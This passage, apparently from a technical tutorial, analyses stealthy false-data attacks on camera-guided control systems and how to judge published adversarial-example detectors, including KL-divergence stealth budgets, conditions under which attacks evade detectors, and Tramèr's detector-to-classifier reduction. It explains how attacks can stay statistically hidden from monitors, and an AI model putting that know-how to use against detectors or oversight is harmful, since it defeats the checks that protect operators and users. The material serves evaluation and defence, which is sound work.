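Khazraei and colleagues use the same term for a stricter condition. For them, ε is the most by which any detector's power may exceed its false-alarm rate at any time, which means that TV never exceeds ε. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, it is enough that the KL divergence of the entire record never exceeds

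log(1/(1 − ε²)).

For ε = 0.1, the budget is about 0.01 nats. A detector with a 1% false alarm rate then catches at most 11% of attacks. Pinsker's inequality would give a budget of 0.02 nats for the same ε. An attack that adds 0.0001 nats per frame uses up the 0.01 nats in 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second. The same attack remains ε-stealthy forever under Bai and colleagues' definition, with ε = 0.0001.

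The table shows what happens to this attack if its evidence accumulates like a steady Gaussian shift and the detector knows the noise.

| Frames | Time | Total KL (nats) | Shift (standard deviations) | Power at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 seconds | 0.01 | 0.14 | 1.4% |
| 1,800 | 1 minute | 0.18 | 0.6 | 4% |
| 18,000 | 10 minutes | 1.8 | 1.9 | 33% |
| 108,000 | 1 hour | 10.8 | 4.65 | 99% |

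An attack can therefore satisfy the per-step definition and still almost certainly be caught within an hour. To stay within the fixed budget for that hour, the attacker must keep the average below one ten-millionth of a nat per frame. Over n frames, the permitted shift per frame shrinks as 1/√n, as in the square-root law for hidden radio transmission.

By comparison, a single frame altered as in the worked example contributes about 3,011 nats, or 300,000 times the whole budget, when the detector knows the pattern. Even if the attacker draws the signs at random, the frame contributes roughly 60 nats.

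### How a long attack can leave a limited trace

An attack can nevertheless continue indefinitely within a fixed budget. Khazraei and colleagues study attackers who may replace the entire image, with no limit on how much any pixel changes. Even a one-pixel sideways shift can change the values along a sharp edge by 100 grey levels. Only the statistical trace has to stay weak, meaning the difference between the distribution of the reported record and that of a normal one.

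The attack's trace in the record can fade because the controller corrects the reported motion. The record then resembles that of a machine recovering from a slight bump, which is common in normal operation. Meanwhile the real machine moves away from where it should be, and the record no longer shows its position. If the first frame contributes 0.001 nats and each later frame contributes 10% less than the one before, the total never exceeds 0.01 nats, however long the attack lasts.

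Khazraei and colleagues prove that an attack can drive a machine out of its safe region with a bounded trace if the following conditions hold:

- With the controller running, the machine returns exponentially fast to its normal operating point.
- Without control, the machine can move arbitrarily far away, even when bounded disturbances also act on it.
- The machine and controller are close enough to linear, relative to how fast the closed loop converges.
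- The attacker estimates the machine's true state accurately enough.

A controller that converges faster makes the conditions for a hidden attack easier to meet, because the trace fades sooner. Better control in normal operation can therefore make a system more vulnerable to one. A machine that diverges faster without control is also more vulnerable. The guarantee applies only while ordinary disturbances stay within certain bounds, which is more likely during a short attack.

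A simpler result, without a camera, shows the same pattern. *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (Khazraei and Pajic, 2022) considers a closed loop in which any two runs with the same disturbances converge exponentially. If the machine is unstable without control, an attacker who knows its state and can alter every sensor can push it any distance while keeping ε as small as desired. The paper's bound on the KL divergence is proportional to the square of the initial falsification. Making the initial falsification ten times smaller therefore lowers the bound by a factor of a hundred, but the attack takes longer to do damage. For the pendulum, the extra delay is only about 0.6 seconds, because its tilt grows exponentially. The car drifts at a steady rate, so the attack would take ten times as long.

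An operator who watches the controller's own estimates may not notice an attack. Khazraei and Pajic (2023) show in *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* that if the closed loop, including its estimator, is stable in this sense, the estimates during an attack converge to what they would have been without it.

### What the attacker has to know

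These attackers know the machine's dynamics and can read and replace the data on its way to the controller. They don't need to know the noise distribution or, in the camera-guided systems, the perception model.

An attack is easier to hide when the attacker knows the machine's current state. Khazraei and colleagues prove that ε can be arbitrarily close to zero if the attacker knows the state exactly. Errors in the attacker's estimate leave a trace that does not fade, so its contributions can keep adding up. An attack on a linear machine needs no estimate. An attacker with no estimate can also succeed against a nonlinear machine, but the conditions get harder to meet as the intended deviation increases.

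When a linear controller uses the perception model's estimates, the bound on the KL divergence grows with both the model's error and the length of the attack. A less accurate model weakens the attacker's guarantee, but it also makes the car steer worse.

The claim that no detector can do better depends on the quality of the false images. In the model, an image depends only on the machine's state and contains no sensor noise. The false image is exactly what the camera would record from the false position. Khazraei and colleagues assume such images exist but do not show how to compute them. A real edited image might have the wrong noise or unnatural relationships between neighbouring pixels, which Liu and colleagues used to detect altered photographs. The detectors in the two case studies examine the perception model's estimates and other sensor readings, not the pixels.

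### What the simulations found

For the pendulum, Khazraei and colleagues trained a perception network on 500 pictures of the rod at different angles and trained a controller by reinforcement learning. The detector compared each reading with a prediction from an extended Kalman filter, a standard method of tracking a machine's state. The difference between the reading and the prediction is called the residual.

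The attack drove the rod to unsafe angles at every tested level of estimation error. The residual stayed at its normal level for errors up to 0.05 and became more noticeable with larger errors. It also stayed at its normal level when the attacker had no estimate.

The paper states that its theorem covers this pendulum if the estimation error is below 0.051, but its own constants do not support this. One condition requires a measure of nonlinearity to be below 0.057, and with those constants the measure is at least 0.08 even for a perfect estimate. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the attack could still work, and it did in simulation. The simulation is evidence about one pendulum and one detector and does not confirm the theorem.

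Two detectors were tested on the car. One looks at the size of each residual, and the other, CUSUM, adds up deviations over time. Both had a false-alarm rate of 5%. In 1,000 simulated runs, the average number of alarms stayed the same after the attack began, even as the car moved away from the centre of the lane.

For the car, the paper reports a nonlinearity measure of 0.0106, which is below the limit of 0.032. (The figures printed beside it multiply to about 0.03, but one of them appears to be the pendulum's. The car's own dimensions give about 0.01.) The condition therefore holds, but the resulting guarantee is weak. With the car's constants, the formula limits the total KL divergence to about 1.9 nats, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.92. That would allow a detector with 93% power at a 1% false-alarm rate. The true divergence may be much smaller than this upper limit, but the simulations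 show only that two common detectors failed.

The guarantee also requires the car's normal motion to stay within set bounds. Khazraei and colleagues estimate the probability of this as almost one because the car stayed within the bounds in all 100 attack-free runs. With 95% confidence, 100 such runs show only that the probability is above about 97%.

### Why KL divergence can mislead over short periods

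Patil, Morgenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks*, measure stealth by KL divergence but warn that this measure may be unsuitable over a finite period. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) repeats the warning and calls better measures critical for applications such as fast anomaly detection.

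The problem comes from Stein's lemma, the theorem behind the per-step definition. The lemma describes how fast one kind of error shrinks as a record becomes very long, and KL divergence determines only this rate. *Finite-sample expansions for the optimal error probability in asymmetric binary hypothesis testing* (2024) studies the corrections for shorter records. The largest correction grows with the square root of the number of observations and depends on how much the log-likelihood ratio varies.

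The correction can be large even after an hour. If the detector keeps its miss rate at 5% against the attack that adds 0.0001 nats per frame, the false-alarm rate after an hour, estimated from the KL divergence alone, is about 2 in 100,000. The exact rate for a Gaussian shift is about 130 in 100,000, which is about 65 times higher.

KL divergence can also be a poor way to rank attacks by how easy they are to detect. Suppose an attack leaves no trace in 99% of runs, but in the other 1% it causes a reading that occurs in only one normal run in a billion. Its KL divergence is about 0.15 nats, yet no detector's power can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than 1 percentage point. For a constant shift in Gaussian noise with the same KL divergence, the best detector's power can exceed its false-alarm rate by 22 points.

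This objection applies to conclusions about short records drawn from the per-step rate, and to the inference that an attack with a large KL divergence must be easy to detect. It does not affect the guarantee that Khazraei and colleagues use, that an attack with a small total KL divergence is hard to detect, because the inequality between KL divergence and TV holds for a record of any length. *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026) instead fixes the length of the record in advance and defines stealthiness through a likelihood-based detector.

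### When the defender does not know the noise

The detection limits hold even for the best possible detector, which knows exactly how normal and attacked records vary. A defender who knows less can't do better, so an ε-stealthy attack stays ε-stealthy when the noise is unknown.

An attack that a well-informed defender would eventually catch may also become permanently undetectable. A steady shift in Gaussian noise that gives the defender 0.0001 nats per frame is about 0.014 noise standard deviations. As in the earlier camera example, an uncertainty of half that size in the sensor's zero point can hide this shift, so the defender no longer has 99% power after an hour.

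In an idealized model by Patil and colleagues, the defender observes a continuous disturbance and knows its normal strength exactly. The defender can detect with certainty any attack that changes this strength, because a continuous record determines the strength exactly. A camera takes separate frames, and its normal noise level is uncertain, so its detector has an SNR wall.

Uncertainty also forces the defender to raise the threshold. *Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks* (Renganathan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2019) considers a defender who knows the mean and covariance of the noise but not its shape. The detector scales the residuals to account for their usual variances and correlations, then adds up their squares to get a score. With p readings per time step, the score averages p, so a threshold of p/α keeps the false-alarm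 rate at or below α for every noise distribution with that mean and covariance.

For two readings and a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is 40, compared with 6.0 for Gaussian noise. An attacker who keeps the score just below the threshold can therefore make the residuals about 2.6 times as large as the Gaussian threshold would allow. Renganathan and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between preventing false alarms and limiting the damage an undetected attacker can do.

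The higher threshold also makes the absence of alarms uninformative. At a threshold of 6.0, ordinary Gaussian noise causes an alarm in 5% of time steps, so 90 steps without one would be suspicious, with a probability of only about 1%. At a threshold of 40, the same noise causes an alarm about twice in a billion steps, so 90 steps without one are expected.

Knowing more about the noise lowers the threshold. If the defender also knows that the score has a variance of 4, as it does for Gaussian noise, Cantelli's inequality (a one-sided version of Chebyshev's) reduces the threshold from 40 to 10.7. *Higher-Order Moment-Based Anomaly Detection* (2020) develops this approach using further moments of the noise.

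How easily a falsification can be detected depends on the noise itself as well as on what the defender knows about it. Khazraei and colleagues calculate the trace for Gaussian noise, and other noise could make the same falsification easier to detect. A small shift in Laplace noise has about twice the KL divergence of the same shift in Gaussian noise of equal variance. Lower noise also makes falsification easier to detect, since halving the standard deviation of Gaussian noise quadruples the KL divergence of a given shift. Khazraei and Pajic point out in their 2022 paper that without noise, any change to the readings is detectable in principle.

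### Independent sensors and lower instability

A sensor that the attacker can't alter will register the machine's real motion. *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Khazraei, Meng and Pajic, 2023) examines this in simulations of drones that follow a moving ground vehicle or land on it. If an attacker falsifies only the camera images, the drone's GPS and motion sensors record its departure from the expected path, and the detector is likely to catch the attack. The attacks that escaped detection also falsified those sensors' readings to match the images. Adding sensors therefore helps only if an attacker who controls the camera can't also control them.

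Suppose the drifting car has a separate position sensor that takes ten readings a second, each with an independent error of 0.5 metres. A test for a drift of 2.5 centimetres per second would reach 99% power at a 1% false-alarm rate after about 14 seconds. By then the car would be about 34 centimetres off centre and still in its lane. GPS errors tend to persist from one reading to the next, so a test using a real receiver would probably take longer.

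The choice of sensor to protect also matters. For linear machines, Khazraei and Pajic's 2022 paper calculates the smallest number of sensors an attacker has to control. The attacker has to control every sensor that registers the unstable motion the attack exploits. A machine may have several kinds of unstable motion, so a designer has to make sure that each shows up in at least one protected sensor.

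Reducing the instability gives the defender more time. If the pendulum's tilt grew at half the rate, it would take about 4 seconds instead of 2 to pass 60 degrees. Khazraei and Pajic report that when an attacker controls all of a linear machine's sensors, these unlimited hidden attacks are possible if and only if the machine is open-loop unstable. Khazraei and colleagues expect open-loop stability to protect nonlinear machines too, but leave the proof for later work. They also warn that a system that doesn't meet their conditions may still be vulnerable.

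Engineers sometimes make a machine unstable on purpose. An unstable aircraft, for example, can change altitude more easily, and stabilizing it would reduce that agility. When engineers can't change the machine, they may be able to change the controller. Patil and colleagues treat control as a game in which the attacker seeks the most damage for a given KL divergence and the controller chooses commands that limit the damage. They test the method on simulated navigation and cruise control. *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2026) notes that researchers have studied stealthiness more in designing attacks than in designing detectors.

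## Judging a published detector

Papers that introduce detectors for image models often report near-perfect results, but later attacks have overturned many of them. A reader can often spot the weakness in the original paper.

### Size, norm and error rates

A claim about detection needs a perturbation size and the norm used to measure it. Papers use different scales for size. A limit of 8/255 means 8 grey levels, while a limit of 0.3 for pixel values between 0 and 1 means about 77. Euclidean lengths also depend on the size of the image. The perturbation in the worked example changes each value by 1 grey level and has a length of 388 grey levels, or about 1.5 on the scale from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, so a perturbation of the same length would change each of them by about 7 grey levels.

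*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) gives an example of a limit too large to be credible. Raghuram and colleagues (2021) reported a detector for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, that missed at most 5% of attacks with a Euclidean length of up to 8.9. An attack of that length changes each pixel by about 81 grey levels if spread evenly, and it exceeds the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed that much change could turn a 3 into a normal 8, which no detector could recognize as an attack.

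The reader should then look for a false-alarm rate and a miss rate at the same threshold. Many papers give only the AUC, which averages the power over all false-alarm rates, including those that nobody would use. Three detectors with an AUC of 0.95 can perform very differently at a false-alarm rate of 1%:

- If the scores are Gaussian and an attack shifts only their mean, the power is 50%.
- If the detector catches 90% of attacks without any false alarms and guesses about the rest, the power is about 90%.
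- If 5% of clean images score higher than every attacked image, the power is zero.

The number of clean test images matters too. If a detector raises no false alarms on 1,000 clean images, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3% (the 95% upper confidence bound). At that rate, a camera running at 30 frames a second would produce about 320 false alarms an hour. If attacks are rare, nearly all the alarms would be false.

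Papers also differ in which clean images they include. *PASA* (Bhusal, Alam and colleagues, 2024) includes only those that the classifier labels correctly. This makes the comparison with attacked images clearer, but a deployed detector also receives clean images that the classifier gets wrong, and it may be more likely to flag those as attacks.

### Harmless noise of the same size

A detector that flags 95% of attacked images may be responding to the attack itself, or only to the images being noisier than usual. Testing it on images with harmless noise of the same size as the attack can separate these explanations. Kalaria and colleagues ran this test on their own detector, which hardly reacted to the noise. They also compared ten earlier methods. By their account, seven had never been tested on random noise, and one could not distinguish it from an attack.

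In *Noise, Why Can't You Bend?* (2026), Shahriar, Wang and colleagues use a stricter control. They study WiFi sensing, in which a neural network infers movements from disturbances in a radio signal. They make harmless noise by randomly shuffling the values of each adversarial perturbation, which preserves its size in every norm but destroys the arrangement that fools the model. They report AUCs between 0.93 and 1.00, but they generated only 100 perturbations for each attack, too few to establish a low false-alarm rate.

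Shuffling also destroys any smoothness in the perturbation, so a detector that reacts only to texture could pass this test. As a further control for images, the tester could add the pattern computed for one photograph to another. This preserves both size and texture, though the tester would have to exclude cases where the pattern also fools the model on the second photograph.

### Attackers who know the detector

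Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* and found that an attacker could evade each one by targeting it specifically. Many papers now include such an adaptive attack, but it may be weak.

Adaptive attacks often pursue two goals at once. In the version that Kalaria and colleagues used, each step moves the pixel values in the direction of

sign[(1 − w) × classifier gradient + w × detector gradient].

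The first gradient points towards a wrong label, and the second towards a less suspicious score. As the weight w rose, the attack evaded the detector more often but fooled the classifier less often. On CIFAR-10, attacks with high weights defeated the detector but rarely produced the wrong label. Kalaria and colleagues conclude that fooling both the classifier and the detector takes a much larger perturbation.

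This conclusion holds only for the attack tested. That attack used a randomly chosen wrong label for each image, whereas a determined attacker would try every wrong label and keep the easiest. The attacker could also adjust the weight for each image. A convincing evaluation would include these variations and report how many attacks both fool the model and pass the detector.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

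A reader can also test whether a claim is plausible without running any attack. Tramèr shows how to turn any detector that is robust at distance ε into a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2. Researchers have tested robust classifiers more thoroughly than detectors, so the reader can compare the claim with the best classifiers' results at ε/2.

In this argument, a detector includes the classifier it protects, so it takes an image and returns either a label or a flag. It is robust on a clean image x at distance ε if it gives x the right label and, for every image within distance ε of x, returns either the right label or a flag. A flag on x itself counts as a failure, because otherwise a detector could succeed by flagging everything.

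The new classifier handles a possibly altered image z as follows:

1. Run the detector on z. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it flags z, search the images within distance ε/2 of z for one that the detector does not flag, and use that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, choose a label at random.

Suppose the detector is robust on x at distance ε, and an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to z. If the detector returns a label for z, the label is right, because z is within ε of x.

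If the detector flags z, the search is certain to succeed, because x is within ε/2 of z and the detector does not flag x. If the search finds some other image w, then w is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x by the triangle inequality. The detector never gives a wrong label within distance ε of x, so its label for w is right. The classifier is therefore robust at ε/2 on every image on which the detector is robust at ε.

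Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes. If a code can detect a certain number of errors in a message, its valid messages must be at least that far apart. A receiver can then correct half that number of errors by choosing the nearest valid message.

The classifier can be written down explicitly, but it is too slow to run. For the image in the worked example, a detector robust to changes of 2 grey levels would give a classifier robust to changes of 1. But the classifier might have to search every image made by raising, lowering or keeping each of the 150,528 values, which is about 10^71,820 images.

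The argument also works in reverse. We can turn a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 into a detector that flags z if any image within ε/2 of z gets a different label from z, and otherwise returns z's label.

If the classifier is robust on x, every image within ε/2 of x gets the right label, so the detector passes x. Now suppose an attacker moves x to z, at most ε away, and the detector returns a wrong label for z. Every image within ε/2 of z must then have that wrong label. But the midpoint between x and z is within ε/2 of both, so it would need to have the right label and the wrong label at once, which is impossible. (Tramèr states this result for any metric, but the proof requires a midpoint. One exists for both the max norm and Euclidean length.)

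The reverse construction loses more accuracy on clean images. If a classifier labels 90% of clean images correctly but is robust on only 60%, the new detector labels only 60% of clean images correctly and flags or mislabels the rest.

Some known limits on classifiers carry over to detectors. If no classifier can reach a certain combination of clean and robust accuracy at distance ε, no detector can reach it at distance 2ε. (Tramèr writes ε/2 in this passage, but the theorem supports only 2ε.)

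### Comparing claims with the best classifiers

Miller and colleagues (2019) reported a CIFAR-10 detector with 75% robust accuracy at a Euclidean distance of 2.9, or about 13 grey levels per value. The reduction implies that a classifier exists with the same robust accuracy at half the distance, 1.45. The best classifier Tramèr could find reached 30% at 1.45.

Many papers report error rates instead of robust accuracy. A classifier with a detector can fail on an image in three ways: the classifier mislabels the clean image, the detector flags the clean image, or the detector misses an attack that fools the classifier. Robust accuracy is therefore at least 1 minus the sum of the three rates. It may be higher, because the sum counts an image once for each way it fails.

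Raghuram and colleagues also tested their detector on CIFAR-10, with adaptive attacks up to a Euclidean distance of 4. The classifier's error rate was 5%, the miss rate at most 19% and the false-alarm rate at most 20%, so the claimed robust accuracy is at least

1 − (5% + 19% + 20%) = 56%.

The best classifier at a distance of 2 reached only 10%. Tramèr concludes that the adaptive attack was probably far from the strongest possible.

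The table lists eight more of the claims Tramèr examined. The claimed accuracies are lower bounds, and distances in grey levels are measured in the max norm.

| Images | Detector's distance | Claimed robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Euclidean, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 grey levels | 66% | 79% |
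| CIFAR-10 | 20 grey levels | 81% | 59% |
| ImageNet | 2 grey levels | 30% | 55% |
| ImageNet | 10 grey levels | 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet | 26 grey levels | 7% | 5% |

Of the 14 defences in the study, 12 implied a classifier better than the state of the art. Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as far better. Seven of them beat the state of the art by more than 20 percentage points, but three beat it by 7 points or less.

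The benchmark classifiers date from 2019 to 2021, so anyone judging a new detector should replace them with the best current ones. Modest progress in classification would reverse the three narrow verdicts. Reversing the verdict on Miller and colleagues' detector would take a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45, two and a half times the earlier record. Each replacement should be trained on the same data as the detector, because the reduction compares what the two can achieve with equal data. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr used a classifier trained without external images.

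A claim that exceeds the benchmark could still be true, because the implied classifier is extremely slow and a slow classifier may be able to be much more robust than a fast one. Tramèr doubts this, since robustness seems to be limited by data rather than computing power. Standard robust training can already make a network resist attacks on all of CIFAR-10's training images, but the network does much worse on new images. Stronger attacks have also broken many of the detectors in the study, and those detectors would remain broken even if the benchmark improved.

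Certified defences can be used to check the factor of two, because their robustness is mathematically proven. One certified classifier reached 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4 grey levels, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8 levels. When those distances were doubled, the figures fell to 33% and 32%. Tramèr gives this comparison less weight because more computing power can certainly help prove that a classifier is robust.

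A claim can also fall below the benchmark. Kalaria and colleagues applied the formula to their own results and found a failure rate of at most 59% for PGD at 8 grey levels on CIFAR-10. This guarantees a robust accuracy of only 41%, well below the 79% of the best classifier at 4 levels in Tramèr's comparison. The claim is therefore plausible, but the PGD attack in that test was not adapted to the detector, and an adaptive attack might lower the figure.

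### Where the reduction does not apply

The reduction preserves the amount of training data but not the computing time, so an efficient robust detector may still exist even if a robust classifier provably needs an impractical amount of computation.

The proof also does not cover patches, because it requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, and patch size does not. For example, an attacker could alter a small square in one corner of an image and then another in the opposite corner. Each change fits in a small patch, but the smallest patch covering both is nearly the whole image.

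The definition of robustness concerns only harmful changes. A detector may pass any altered image that still gets the right label, so the reduction sets no limit on detecting changes regardless of whether they are harmful. It also assumes that the detector's only input is the image. The energy test in the worked example subtracts the clean photograph, which the new classifier would not have. The reduction also does not cover tests on batches of images, because they do not decide about individual images.

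A paper may claim only that its detector catches certain published attacks by attackers who do not know about it. The reduction does not contradict this claim, however high the detection rate. Tramèr treats these detection results as estimates of worst-case performance, which is fair when a paper presents them that way.

Nothing in the proof is specific to image classifiers. It would also apply to a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in words, provided small changes to the image do not alter which answers are acceptable. The benchmark would then be the best robust accuracy on the same questions.

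### Two results on weak perturbations

Kumar (2018), in *A general metric for identifying adversarial images*, treats each colour channel of an image as a matrix. The singular value decomposition splits a matrix into a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. Images usually have a few large singular values and many small ones, and an adversarial perturbation changes the small ones proportionally more.

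The score is the sum of the squares of the small singular values, roughly those below 1% of the largest. The detector flags an image if its score is below the 5th percentile of clean scores or above the 95th, so the false-alarm rate is 10%. On MNIST it caught every attack with a per-pixel limit of 0.01 or more. On CIFAR-10 it caught about 90% of attacks at a limit of 0.01, and between 78% and 81% at 0.3.

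The detector failed against FGSM when the perturbation limit ε was 0.0001. Kumar explains that the score changes only in proportion to ε². (The terms proportional to ε average to zero if the perturbation is unrelated to the image.) Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 therefore reduces the change in the score by a factor of about 10,000. The energy test loses power for the same reason.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the detector failed at about 0.03 grey levels, and the weakest attack it caught had a limit of 2.55. The worked example's change of 1 grey level lies between these values, where the detector was not tested. On MNIST, the upper threshold is 0.0027, and a change of 1 grey level in all 784 pixels has a total energy of about 0.012. Roughly, more than a fifth of that energy would have to fall on the small singular values to push a score from near zero past the threshold. For a change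 of 0.0001 per pixel, the size at which the detector failed, the total energy is 0.3% of the threshold.

Kumar did not report a test with random noise, which would also raise the small singular values. The score probably responds to any change with enough energy, harmful or not.

In *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* (2024, published at CVPR 2025), Wang, Li and colleagues train a neural network to recognize attacks that were not in its training data. They apply the FGSM attack to clean images and estimate the mean and covariance of the resulting noise. For each training batch, they alter these values slightly at random and draw new noise from the altered distribution. They keep the noise only around edges in the most important parts of the image and add it to half the clean images. The network then learns to distinguish the noisy images from the clean ones.

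Wang and colleagues justify this with a theorem that adversarial noise distributions lie close together, so that the altered distributions cover them all. The theorem proves less than it seems to, because they define two distributions as close if the distance between them is below some positive number, which is true of any finite distance. Harmless random noise within the same limit is also close to adversarial noise by this definition.

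The training noise is also not computed for the image it is added to, so it would probably rarely fool a classifier. The network may therefore have learned to flag noise in general. A test with harmless noise of the same size would settle the question, but the main paper doesn't report one.

When attackers did not know about the detector, its AUC against gradient-based attacks limited to 4 grey levels was at least 0.986 on a subset of ImageNet and above 0.99 on CIFAR-10. When they knew both the classifier and the detector, the AUC on CIFAR-10 was between 0.90 and 0.92. If the scores are roughly Gaussian, this drop in AUC corresponds to a fall in power at a 1% false-alarm rate from about 83% to about 33%. The adaptive attack gave equal weight to fooling the classifier and fooling the detector, so other weights might have lowered the AUC further. The main paper does not report how many of the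 adaptive attacks still fooled the classifier.

Tramèr left out detectors reported with only an AUC because he saw no way to derive a useful bound from it. The ROC-area bound does give a weak one: a detector with an AUC of A has a threshold at which its total error is at most √(2(1 − A)). For an AUC of 0.99, this is 14%. With a classifier error of, say, 5%, the claimed robust accuracy at 4 grey levels would be at least 81%. The best CIFAR-10 classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 85% at 2 levels, so the claim does not imply a breakthrough.

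The paper also shows that a detector can fail badly against an unfamiliar kind of attack. EPSAD, an earlier detector that uses an image-generating diffusion model, had an AUC of 0.999 against PGD. Its AUC was only 0.15 against Diff-PGD, which uses a diffusion model to make its changes look natural, so EPSAD usually rated attacked images as less suspicious than clean ones. Perturbation Forgery's AUC against Diff-PGD was 0.92, lower than against any of the gradient-based attacks. EPSAD also took about 4 seconds per image, while Perturbation Forgery processed about 20 images a second, which is still fewer than the 30 a camera produces.

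Every attack with a fixed limit in the main paper used a limit of 4 grey levels, so the results do not show how weak a perturbation the detector can catch.

### Plotting attack success against detection

An attack matters only if it both fools the model and evades the detector. To find the perturbation sizes at which this happens, a reader can plot two quantities at each size: the share of attacks that fool the model, and the detector's power against those successful attacks at a false-alarm rate low enough for practical use. Multiplying the first by one minus the power gives the share of attacks that do both.

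The next table does this for the worked example. It lists the power of the energy test at a 1% false-alarm rate. The success rates are invented for illustration.

| Change per value (grey levels) | Attacks that fool the model | Power | Attacks that fool the model and pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 1.3% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 40% | 5% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 66% | 27% |
| 1 | 95% | ~100% | ~0% |

The greatest danger is at 0.25 grey levels, where most attacks fail to fool the model. A paper that tested only changes of 1 grey level would report near-perfect detection and miss the problem. (An 8-bit file cannot store a quarter of a grey level, but changing one value in 16 by a full level gives a perturbation of the same Euclidean length.)

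Published tests often cover sizes at which detection is easiest. The detector of Bhusal and colleagues adds random noise to an image and measures two effects: how much the classifier's output changes, and how much the estimated importance of each pixel changes. They report these AUCs for a VGG network on CIFAR-10:

| Limit (grey levels) | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
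| 32 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The figures at 8 levels and below matter most for security, and those at 32 and 64 matter little. In Kalaria and colleagues' experiment, on a different CIFAR-10 network, PGD already fooled the classifier on nearly every image at 8 levels, so an attacker would have no reason to use more. At 8 levels the AUC for PGD is 0.74, which corresponds to a power of about 8% at a 1% false-alarm rate if the scores are Gaussian.

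Success also depends on the method of attack. In one of Shahriar and colleagues' WiFi experiments, an iterative attack succeeded every time with perturbations that had an average Euclidean length of 225, while FGSM succeeded only 87% of the time with a length of 268. Each attack therefore needs its own pair of curves, and the detector should be judged by its result against the attack it detects least well.

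The plot can also reveal a weak adaptive attack. An attacker allowed to change each value by up to 64 grey levels can still change it by only 8, so under the best possible attack, the share of inputs that fool the model and pass the detector never falls as the limit rises. If a paper's adaptive results show this share falling, the attack made larger changes when smaller ones would have worked better, and the true detection rate at the higher limit is lower than the paper reports.
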